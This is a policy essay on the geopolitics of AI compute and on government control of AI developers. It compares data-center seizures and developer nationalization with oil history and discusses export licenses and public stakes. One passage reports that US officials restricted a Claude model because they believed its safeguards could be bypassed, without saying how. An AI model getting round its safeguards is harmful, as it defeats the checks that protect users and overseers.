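In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate the countries where AI suppliers have their headquarters from the countries where the work takes place, which is close to the distinction between home and host states. They divide the supply chain into 137 elements. Swiss companies are active in nine of these elements, but only one has production in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are active in one, while four have production in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that neither hosting production nor being home to a supplier's headquarters is enough to give a government control.

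Most AI compute is not in a foreign host state. The research group Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where the chips have gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the computing power in the United States, about 10 percent in China and roughly 18 percent in all other countries combined.

The Gulf states have the largest ambitions among host states. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and for imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Saudi Arabia's deals at the time included more than $80 billion of AI investment in both directions. Norway is a smaller example. When OpenAI announced a data center there in 2025, it promised to work toward priority access for Norwegian start-ups and researchers and to offer spare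 capacity to the rest of northern Europe.

Taiwan hosts chip factories, which matter more than data centers because every other country needs their output. But its main chipmaker, TSMC, is Taiwanese, so Taiwan is the home state as well as the host state. Its government could require licenses for chip exports, much as China does for rare earths, and would not need to seize anything.

Taiwan depends on other countries too. A single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and American companies supply other essential equipment and design most of the AI chips. Taiwan also relies on American support against China, which claims the island. Taiwan could do enormous damage by withholding chips, but it would hurt the countries whose machines and protection it needs. The United States is already pressing TSMC to move some production there, and would have reason to press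 harder if Taiwan threatened to withhold chips.

### What a government would get by seizing a data center

In Vernon's theory, a company loses bargaining power once it has sunk its money into a host country. This is partly true of a data center. The owner cannot move the building, the cooling system or the power connection, and a government that took them could use them for decades. The chips have a shorter useful life, and the owner already planned to replace them.

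A government that seized a site with 1 percent of the world's AI capacity in January 2026 would have gained the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power. The world total was then more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If the government kept every chip running but could not buy new ones, its share would shrink as other countries added capacity.

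How quickly it shrinks depends on the measure. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks largely by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Li estimated this from chip sales and an index of chip performance (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The index also covers memory and the speed of communication between chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*).

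The table compares the seized site with an oil field that also starts with 1 percent of the world total. It assumes that the field's output falls by 5 percent a year, that world oil output stays level and that compute keeps growing at the same rates.

| Share of the world total | At seizure | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center, if capacity grows 4.6 times a year | 1% | 0.22% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
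| Data center, if capacity grows 2.6 times a year | 1% | 0.38% | 0.15% | 0.06% |
| Oil field | 1% | 0.95% | 0.90% | 0.86% |

If the oil field declined by 5 percent a year, it would take about 30 years to lose the same share that the data center loses in the first year at the faster rate. Even at 10 percent a year, it would take more than 14 years.

The faster rate probably won't last. Epoch AI expects the growth in agent-running capacity to slow, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024. The second row is therefore a better guide to later years. At that rate, the government would still be left with about a seventh of its original share after two years.

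A falling share matters most to a government that wants to train leading models or have power over other countries. If it mainly wants money, the cost of equivalent chips is a better measure of the site's value. Epoch AI estimates that the performance each dollar buys in AI chips has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023, so the cost of matching a given set of chips falls by about a third a year. In an invented example, the seized site cost $10 billion, including $7 billion for chips. After three years, the same computing power would cost about $2.1 billion. If the building and power connection kept their value of $3 billion, the site would be worth about $5.1 billion, or half its original cost.

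The government would also have to keep the site working without the supplier. Yew and colleagues note that Nvidia's licenses for the commercial use of its AI software start at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, licenses for 100,000 chips would cost $450 million a year. A government that had seized the chips might not pay for licenses, and some of the software is open source. But the government would lose updates and technical help, and when parts failed it might have to take replacements from other machines.

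Oil-producing states had a milder version of this problem. Yew and her co-authors write that these states still depended on foreign expertise after nationalization, because their workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' equipment. But they could still sell oil from old pumps at the full market price, while a state with old chips would have to compete with newer chips that do the same work for less.

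### Export licenses as a home state's hold

The United States can punish a seizure without sending troops by refusing licenses for the next shipment of chips. The host could then lose far more than it gained. For example, if the UAE government seized a site with 100,000 chips, it could lose the right to import 500,000 a year under the 2025 plan.

American officials already use licenses to influence what happens inside other countries' data centers. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 applies to advanced chips anywhere in the world. Exporters need a license if they know a data center will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers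 in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also covers later changes in how a data center uses its chips. If a host state took over a site and began renting a large part of it to Chinese companies, it would need American permission even if the chips had arrived years earlier. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license or may "face future export restrictions".

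Another part of the rule would penalize a takeover more directly. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers and users with headquarters in the United States. A qualifying American company can therefore get chips for a data center in Malaysia without a license. If Malaysia nationalized the data center, the exemption would apparently no longer apply.

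The United States can use export licenses to reward host states as well as to threaten them. ServerNews, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that by July 2026 the United States had given the UAE long-awaited permission to buy advanced chips in large numbers, after the UAE helped it in a military campaign in the Middle East. The British and American governments had no comparable leverage over the oil states in the 1970s. Those states wanted weapons and technical help, but their wells would have kept producing without shipments from the United States.

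Control over the supply of AI chips is incomplete. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz thinks smuggling could explain the gap (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in April 2026, would make companies verify that AI chips remain in authorized locations (Wired-Gov, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026). Smugglers might keep a small site supplied with chips, but a government would find it difficult to restock a huge, well-known one in secret.

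China could also become an alternative supplier of chips, as France and the Soviet Union became alternative buyers of Iraq's oil in 1972. Modern Diplomacy puts Chinese chips about three years behind American ones. At the recent rate of improvement, three-year-old chips offer less than a third as much performance per dollar as new ones. Chinese chips would still be good enough for many purposes, but China is short of computing power and would have to decide how much to spare.

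American policy may make this alternative more attractive. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration said four months later that it would not enforce them, but it formally withdrew most of them only in November 2026, when it imposed the new controls. Egan warns that heavy restrictions encourage even close allies to look for other suppliers. A government deciding whether to depend on American chips has to consider what Washington might allow in five years as well as what it allows now. The home state therefore has a commitment problem too, because an administration cannot easily bind its successors.

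### What hosts could still gain

A host state that seized a data center could run existing AI models on it without new chips, including models that anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models are only six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. The seized servers might also contain a private model's weights, if the owner had not erased them in time.

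The site could run many AI agents. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. One percent of that compute could run between a few hundred thousand and several million. A small state that wanted help with its tax office, hospitals and schools might be satisfied with this for years, even if its share of the world's compute fell.

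Old chips can also become more useful as software improves. Egan cites research finding that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a seized site with the same chips could train almost three times as many such models after a year. Its rivals would benefit from the same improvements, so the site would not catch up, but it could do more than on the day it was seized.

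The price of computing power might even rise. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts a shortage if recent trends continue, especially for the long tasks that agents perform. Customers would then have fewer alternatives and might rent older chips from a government they did not entirely trust. This would resemble the early 1970s, when the loss of America's spare oil production capacity made it less risky for host states to seize oil fields. But a shortage would also make it more painful for a host state to be refused new chips, which weakens the parallel.

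A seizure could bring short-term benefits, but most host states could probably gain more by leaving the owner in place. They could, for example, tax the electricity. A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on a five-gigawatt campus running at full power would raise about $440 million a year.

Another way is to claim part of the computing power, as early concessions gave governments a royalty on oil. Suppose a host reserves a fifth of a site that has 1 percent of world capacity. If the owner expands the site as fast as the world total grows, the host keeps 0.2 percent of world capacity. If the host instead seized the whole site and could not expand it, its share would fall from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent after one year at the faster rate in the table, and continue to fall. At the slower rate, its share would drop below 0.2 percent during the second year. A single site is unlikely to grow as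 fast as the world total for long, because it would run out of electricity. But even an owner who only replaced old chips with better ones would keep the host's fifth up to date.

Hosts have some bargaining strength because companies need what they offer. According to Egan, limited energy and slow permitting threaten to hold back data centers in the United States, while some other countries have spare energy, money and flexible rules. A host with several gigawatts to spare may therefore be in a strong position even before the investment, when Vernon expected hosts to be weakest, and it can write a tax or reserved capacity into the first contract.

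Once a data center is running, the host state's bargaining position would rise and fall with the life of the chips. Just after the owner has filled the building, the host can ask for more, because leaving would mean abandoning the site or moving tens of thousands of machines. When the chips need replacing a few years later, the owner can put the new ones somewhere else. Oil companies had no such regular chance to reconsider. A government that demands too much may therefore keep the old chips but lose the next generation, even if it never seizes anything.

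### Could a compute OPEC form?

An organization of data center hosts would be much weaker than OPEC if it tried to withhold supply. Even if every country except the United States and China joined, its members would have only about 18 percent of the world's compute. If they all switched off a tenth of their chips, the world would lose 1.8 percent of its capacity. With raw capacity growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, the industry adds that much in about a week.

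The Arab production cuts of 1973 removed about 9 percent of the oil supply. To cut the compute supply by the same share, the host states would have to turn off half of their chips, and five weeks of growth in the compute supply would make up the loss. Customers would still notice, since they had been counting on that growth, and a sudden cut might disrupt services that could not quickly move elsewhere. But the hosts would have to make ever deeper cuts to keep the price up for long.

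Withholding compute would also cost host states more than withholding oil cost the producers. A state that leaves oil in the ground can sell it later, perhaps at a higher price, but an idle chip's computing time is lost for good, and the chip loses value while it sits unused. States that cut back could also lose customers to new competitors, because any country with enough power and permission to buy chips can build a data center, whereas only countries with oil can compete with OPEC.

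No single host state is large enough to gain by cutting compute output on its own, as Saudi Arabia sometimes can with oil. Only the United States has enough compute to try, but its companies own much of that compute and want to sell more, so its government would be very unlikely to organize a cut to help data centers in the Gulf.

Countries that control chipmaking would form a more powerful group. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and the United States together have most of the essential factories, machines and designs. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korean companies, currently limits how many AI chips the industry can make. If these countries agreed to restrict exports, buyers would have almost no alternative suppliers outside China.

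The states that supply chips and chipmaking equipment already cooperate to some extent through American-led controls on what China can buy. This resembles the oil majors' control of tankers and refineries more than it resembles OPEC, because the states restricting supply are mostly the suppliers' home states, and they want to keep chips from a rival rather than raise the price for everyone. A group of these states that tried to act against the United States would soon struggle, because its members need American designs and equipment, and several need American military protection.

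Gretzinger doubts that anyone will negotiate general rules for compute, because the few states that control it may never need to compromise with the rest. This is possible, but OPEC began with weak states facing seven powerful companies, and a large market can also give a government leverage. Gretzinger gives the example of the European Union, which has little leading compute but could demand reserved capacity or local data processing in return for access to its customers. The threat to deny access is credible because AI companies need large markets to pay for their chips. But carrying it out would hurt European businesses, which would lose access to the best models.

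OPEC's first decade, when its members improved their tax terms without limiting production, may be a better model for data center hosts than the embargo of 1973. Hosts could publish their contracts and agree on a minimum tax or a minimum share of reserved capacity, so that companies could not play one country against another. Even this would be difficult, because a country that wanted its first big data center could stay out of the agreement and offer companies better terms. An agreement would work best among countries that have something companies cannot easily find elsewhere, such as several gigawatts of available power or hundreds of millions of customers.

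## Whether home states could take control of AI models and their developers

A government that seizes a foreign company's data center still depends on other countries for new chips. The United States would have less of this problem if it took over an AI developer, because it has the main chip designers and most of the world's compute. Its bigger problem would be that much of what makes a developer valuable is hard to seize.

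### What a state would gain

The model is the easiest thing for a state to take. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, so they could fit on one large hard drive (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). A government could run the model in a data center, though not on a home computer.

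Weights lose their value quickly because free models catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long the best downloadable models took to match the scores of publicly available closed models. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American downloadable model was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January at four months. If that continues, a model a government seized in January would have a free equivalent by about May. An unreleased model would keep its lead for longer, since developers may reach a given score privately well before they release a model.

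Weights also do not show how to make a better model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on December 4 that the growth of model capabilities in recent years has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods rather than more computing. Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had generally guessed higher.

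Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarizes a good example from Kaplan's data. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of abilities. The first stage cannot explain the difference, which Kaplan attributes to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks and learns from feedback.

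Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If a government took over a developer and the developer's methods stopped improving, it would need about six times as much compute as its rivals to train an equally good model after one year, and about 36 times as much after two.

Developers guard these methods closely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that even in December, Anthropic did not publish which algorithms were new or how much each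 had contributed. A government with the company's files could read the methods that staff had written down, but it would need the staff to develop new ones.

It would also need chips for experiments. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that combines the two:

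progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work by AI systems as well as people. The formula gives a rough idea of what would happen if staff left after a takeover.

| Research labor | Research compute | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 100% |
| Half | Unchanged | 68% |
| Half | Doubled | 93% |
| One-tenth | Unchanged | 28% |

A government with plenty of chips could therefore make up for losing half of the researchers, but could hardly make up for losing nearly all of them. The formula probably understates the damage because it treats all labor alike, whereas the best researchers would find new jobs most easily.

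### Four steps of control

Governments can control a developer without seizing it. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a summer 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, describes a likely American path in four steps, the last of which the government would consider only if the others failed or a crisis occurred.

| Step | What the government gets | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports, test results and early access to models | Executive order of June 2026 |
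| Conditional permission | A say in who may use a model, and when | Temporary restriction of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 |
| Operational integration | Models inside military and intelligence systems | Anthropic's work for the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Ownership | Shares in a developer, or all of it | Proposals only |

#### Visibility

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His own order of June 2026 rejects licensing and sets up a voluntary 30-day process for developers to give the government access to a model before release. Testing under this order is classified. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects early access whether or not the law requires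 it.

Early access matters more now that training compute has become a poor guide to a model's abilities. California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models from 2026 fall below it. In June Anthropic suggested cutting the threshold for large developers to a tenth, 自由時報 reports. If developers need a sixth as much compute each year for the same abilities, that cut would restore the original coverage for only about 15 months.

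#### Conditional permission

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a more restricted model, Mythos 5. Soon afterward, the US government had Anthropic restrict access to Fable 5 because officials believed they knew of a way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. According to the Cairo Review, companies, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision, with no clear rule about who had the final say.

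The restriction did not last. By December 3 a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had the highest score of any publicly available model in Raschka's comparison. Anthropic now wants Congress to give regulators a formal power to block a release. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) describes the company's draft bill, which would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage.

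#### Operational integration

Anthropic had already brought Claude into classified government systems when it and the Pentagon disagreed in early 2026 over how the model could be used. The company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly objected to these limits. The Cairo Review interprets the dispute as being about whether the company or the government decides how the government may use a model it depends on.

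The government kept using Anthropic's models despite the dispute. By June, according to press reports the essay cites, the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Owning shares in Anthropic might not have helped the government settle the dispute, just as Britain got no extra oil from BP in 1973 despite being a shareholder.

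#### Ownership and a share of the money

In 2025 the US government acquired almost 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to grant $2.013 billion to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computers, in return for shares. Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that GlobalFoundries planned to give up a stake of about 1 percent.

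The US government also claimed part of the revenue from some chip sales. In 2025 it blocked Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then relented after the company's chief executive lobbied Trump. In exchange for export licenses, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue from such sales. This works like an oil royalty, but it brings in nothing if China doesn't buy the chips. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts how Chinese officials told their developers not to buy the H20, and how a regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

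No comparable deal with an AI developer had gone beyond discussion by late July 2026.

| Who proposed it | When | Public stake |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders | June 2026 | 50% of large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic |
| President Trump | June 2026 | Unspecified "pieces" of the big developers |
| OpenAI | Reported in July 2026 | 5% of each leading developer |

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that Trump told reporters a partnership with the public "would be a beautiful thing". Trump was under pressure from supporters who distrust the AI companies. Sanders had proposed his 50 percent stake days earlier, and Trump said he and Sanders were not that far apart on economics.

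White House officials had been discussing the idea of a government stake with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reported that all the leading developers would contribute in Altman's version. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July. OpenAI's plan would probably need approval from Congress, where Sanders's bill had no co-sponsors at that point.

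These examples do not fit the four steps exactly. The American government restricted Fable 5 without owning any of Anthropic, and the government's shares in Intel did not give it a board seat. A passive stake is nominally on the last step but gives the state less control than early access does. The government can ask for more control when it wants to, as it did in the Venezuelan oil deal, which gave it a veto over board appointments.

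### Security

Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of a few very rich men. The Cairo Review makes the security argument less dramatically. A government might decide it needs control if, for example, a model could find unknown software flaws or help create a biological weapon, or if officials learned of a major advance too late. It would also want assured access to a model once its armed forces depended on it. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for AI far beyond human ability.

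Taking over American developers would not stop anyone from downloading Kimi. At the current lag, the government would keep a dangerous ability from the public for three or four months, or somewhat longer if the American model were never released. Those months could still be useful. Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to selected companies and organizations responsible for critical software, so that they could use it defensively before others had anything similar, but it did this without a takeover. American control could also push foreign customers toward Chinese models, since they might worry that Washington would cut off their access to American ones.

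According to the Cairo Review essay, the United States is more likely to treat AI developers like arms manufacturers. The developers would stay private, but they would need security clearances, report to the government and give it priority in a crisis. This would address most of the security concerns in the essay. It would be less effective against a developer that hid a dangerous model, because outside inspectors depend on the company for information. Depending on oil companies for information also made governments want to run their own oil fields.

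### A public share of the gains

If AI makes a few companies enormously rich, the public has a claim to some of the money, especially where it has paid for research, power lines or computing. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, adds that a small public stake could also help the companies by making them seem more legitimate to people who worry about their jobs. India may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support.

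A 5 percent government stake in an AI developer would raise less than one might expect from the debate. In July 2026, such a stake in OpenAI would have been worth more than $40 billion. If the government sold it and divided the proceeds, each American household would receive a single payment of about $300. The table shows what different stakes would bring in each year from a developer that earns $100 before tax, pays the 21 percent federal corporate tax and distributes all its remaining profit.

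| Public stake | Tax | Dividend | Government's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $21 | $0 | $21 |
| 5% | $21 | $4 | $25 |
| 50% | $21 | $39.50 | $60.50 |

The government could get the same $25 without owning anything by raising the tax on AI developers by 4 percentage points. Anthropic reportedly preferred a dividend for citizens funded by taxes. Sanders's plan would give the public more than the half of Aramco's profits that Saudi Arabia received in 1950.

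Shares have two advantages over a tax. Many developers still lose money and so owe little or no tax on profits, but their shares are already valuable. A company can also move its taxable profit to another country, as the oil majors did, while a shareholder owns part of the whole business wherever it reports its profit. However, the shares could become worthless. Kalash wants the government to rule out a bailout in advance, because a state that owns part of a failing developer would be tempted to rescue it. A tax and a passive stake are both reasonable ways to share the gains, and a complete takeover is unnecessary for that purpose.

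### Accountability

The restriction of Fable 5 was untidy, but the alternative is to let a company's unelected executives decide alone when a model is safe enough to release. People outside the company would bear much of the harm if the executives were wrong. Ackerman objects to Anthropic's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries partly for this reason.

Nationalization would make an elected government responsible for the decision, but it would also make that government the developer's owner, customer and regulator. Kalash warns that a state with shares in a developer may be less willing to investigate it, and he suggests putting the shares in a separate fund with few or no voting rights. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it. The American government owned no part of the oil majors in 1953, yet it dropped its criminal case against them because it depended on them.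 If the NSA relied on Anthropic's models, a safety regulator could similarly be reluctant to act against the company.

Developers have proposed ways to limit themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that companies adopt common limits, and that each company not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan agrees that some shared measures are useful. Anthropic's version would include outside evaluators with access to the companies' internal work. Voluntary limits could start sooner than a law, but a company that fell behind would have a strong reason to abandon them. Regulators with the power to block a release, as in Anthropic's draft bill, would counter that incentive better than self-restraint or public ownership.

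### Would the staff stay?

Researchers can resign, and a government cannot make them invent anything. If it took over a single developer, many of its researchers could move to a nearby competitor. If it took over all of them, researchers who objected would have to go abroad or change careers, so fewer might leave, but those who stayed would no longer have rivals to beat.

Oil states often retained expertise after a takeover by keeping the former owners on, as Saudi Arabia did with Aramco's. A government could similarly buy an AI developer and leave its managers and salaries unchanged, but it would then have to accept much of the independence that had made it want to take over the developer.

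AI may also reduce the need for staff. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that in June 2026 the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If AI systems did three-quarters of the research labor and half of the human researchers left, total research labor would fall by only an eighth, and the loss of progress under Greenblatt's formula would be about 7 percent instead of 32 percent.

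This reply is likely to get stronger, but the evidence is still uncertain. METR attributes about 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, while Tadepalli thinks the share falls below half after accounting for the company's extra compute. Code is also easier to count than good ideas. For now, losing the people who choose the experiments would probably do more harm than losing the same number who carry them out.

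### What a takeover would cost

The American constitution requires the government to pay just compensation, normally the market price, when it takes private property. If 5 percent of OpenAI was worth more than $40 billion, taking the whole company at the market price would have cost more than $800 billion. By comparison, Venezuela paid about $1 billion for its entire oil industry in 1976.

Oil-producing states kept down the price of nationalization by refusing to pay owners for future profits. An American court would be unlikely to accept that, and future profits make up most of an AI developer's value. Some owners would also be awkward to expropriate, such as MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund that holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A president would need a legal basis as well. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from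 Congress, even during the Korean War.

A government can avoid most of the cost of compensation by not taking ownership. Contracts, export licenses and limits on release cost it little, and OpenAI has discussed giving shares away. In a crisis, Congress might pass a law quickly, and a developer that investors had abandoned would be much cheaper to take over. The law on compensation therefore makes a sudden seizure difficult in normal times but does little to prevent gradual control.

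### Concentrated state power

A government already controls the army and the police. If it also owned the best models, it could use them to watch its citizens or shape what they read. Kalash fears that politicians would interfere in what models may say. Anthropic's refusal to help with mass surveillance of Americans shows that a private developer can sometimes prevent such uses of its models, but a state-owned developer would find it much harder to refuse.

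Supporters of nationalization can answer that this power is already concentrated in companies that voters cannot remove. That is fair, but it does not make a single owner safer than several competing ones. Supporters can also point to safeguards such as independent courts and Kalash's separate fund. These work only for a passive stake, because a government that wants to decide who may use a model needs the powers that Kalash would take away from it.

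The danger of abuse seems to me the best argument against a complete takeover, because it grows as the state gains more control for the sake of security. The argument also applies to operational integration, since an agency that secretly uses a developer's models may acquire much of the same power with less public debate than a nationalization law would cause.

### Steering in China

China has less need to seize its AI developers because it already has many ways to direct them. Companies must register their models, and officials can influence them through security reviews, data rules, government purchasing and access to compute. State-owned companies are building large computing centers and bringing private firms into national projects. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing is further from formal nationalization than many Americans assume, but closer than Washington to controlling how developers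 behave. Chinese officials also worry about losing talent. A takeover could drive away engineers and slow the competition that made the companies useful, so the more likely mistake is gradual interference that has the same effect. The essay predicts harsher measures if an important developer resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious accident, or if there were a war over Taiwan. Even then, it says, stricter licenses and direct orders would come before expropriation.

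### How the position compares with 1914 and 1943

Some conditions from Britain's purchase of Anglo-Persian shares and from Ickes's failed bid for Aramco are present today.

| | Anglo-Persian, 1914 | Aramco, 1943 | AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military interest | Fuel for the navy | Oil for future wars | Models for cyber operations and intelligence |
| Need for public money | Urgent | Little, once the king had American aid | Little while investors keep paying |
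| Other help it wanted | A large, reliable customer | Diplomatic support | Chips, power, permits and government contracts |
| What the government offered | New capital | The owners' past costs | Political goodwill, in OpenAI's case |
| Owners' response | Asked for the deal | Refused | OpenAI offered 5%; Anthropic had held no talks by July |

The military interest is as strong as it was in either oil case. The main difference from 1914 is that AI developers aren't short of capital. As long as private investors will pay for the next generation of models, a developer can turn down the government's money, as Socal and Texaco did. But Kalash notes that the leading developers need huge sums and that their profits remain uncertain. If investors became unwilling to keep funding a developer, a government could buy new shares on terms much like Churchill's, and the company might welcome those terms.

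OpenAI's offer resembles the cheap oil reserve that Texaco's chairman offered the government in early 1943. Each company offered something limited that could protect the rest of its business. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*, describes OpenAI as trying to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and over who should profit from them. Altman wants every leading developer to contribute, which would also avoid one problem from 1943, when competitors attacked the government for backing a single company. But OpenAI's competitors would then have to give up shares too.

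In 1943 the government gave aid before it asked for shares. It has recently used a better order, requiring the quantum computing companies to hand over shares to get their grants. Developers will keep asking for power, permits and contracts, and the government could attach conditions to each. It would have the most influence when a developer needed its help urgently, and at that point it would gain more by asking for safety tests or early access than by taking a small passive stake.
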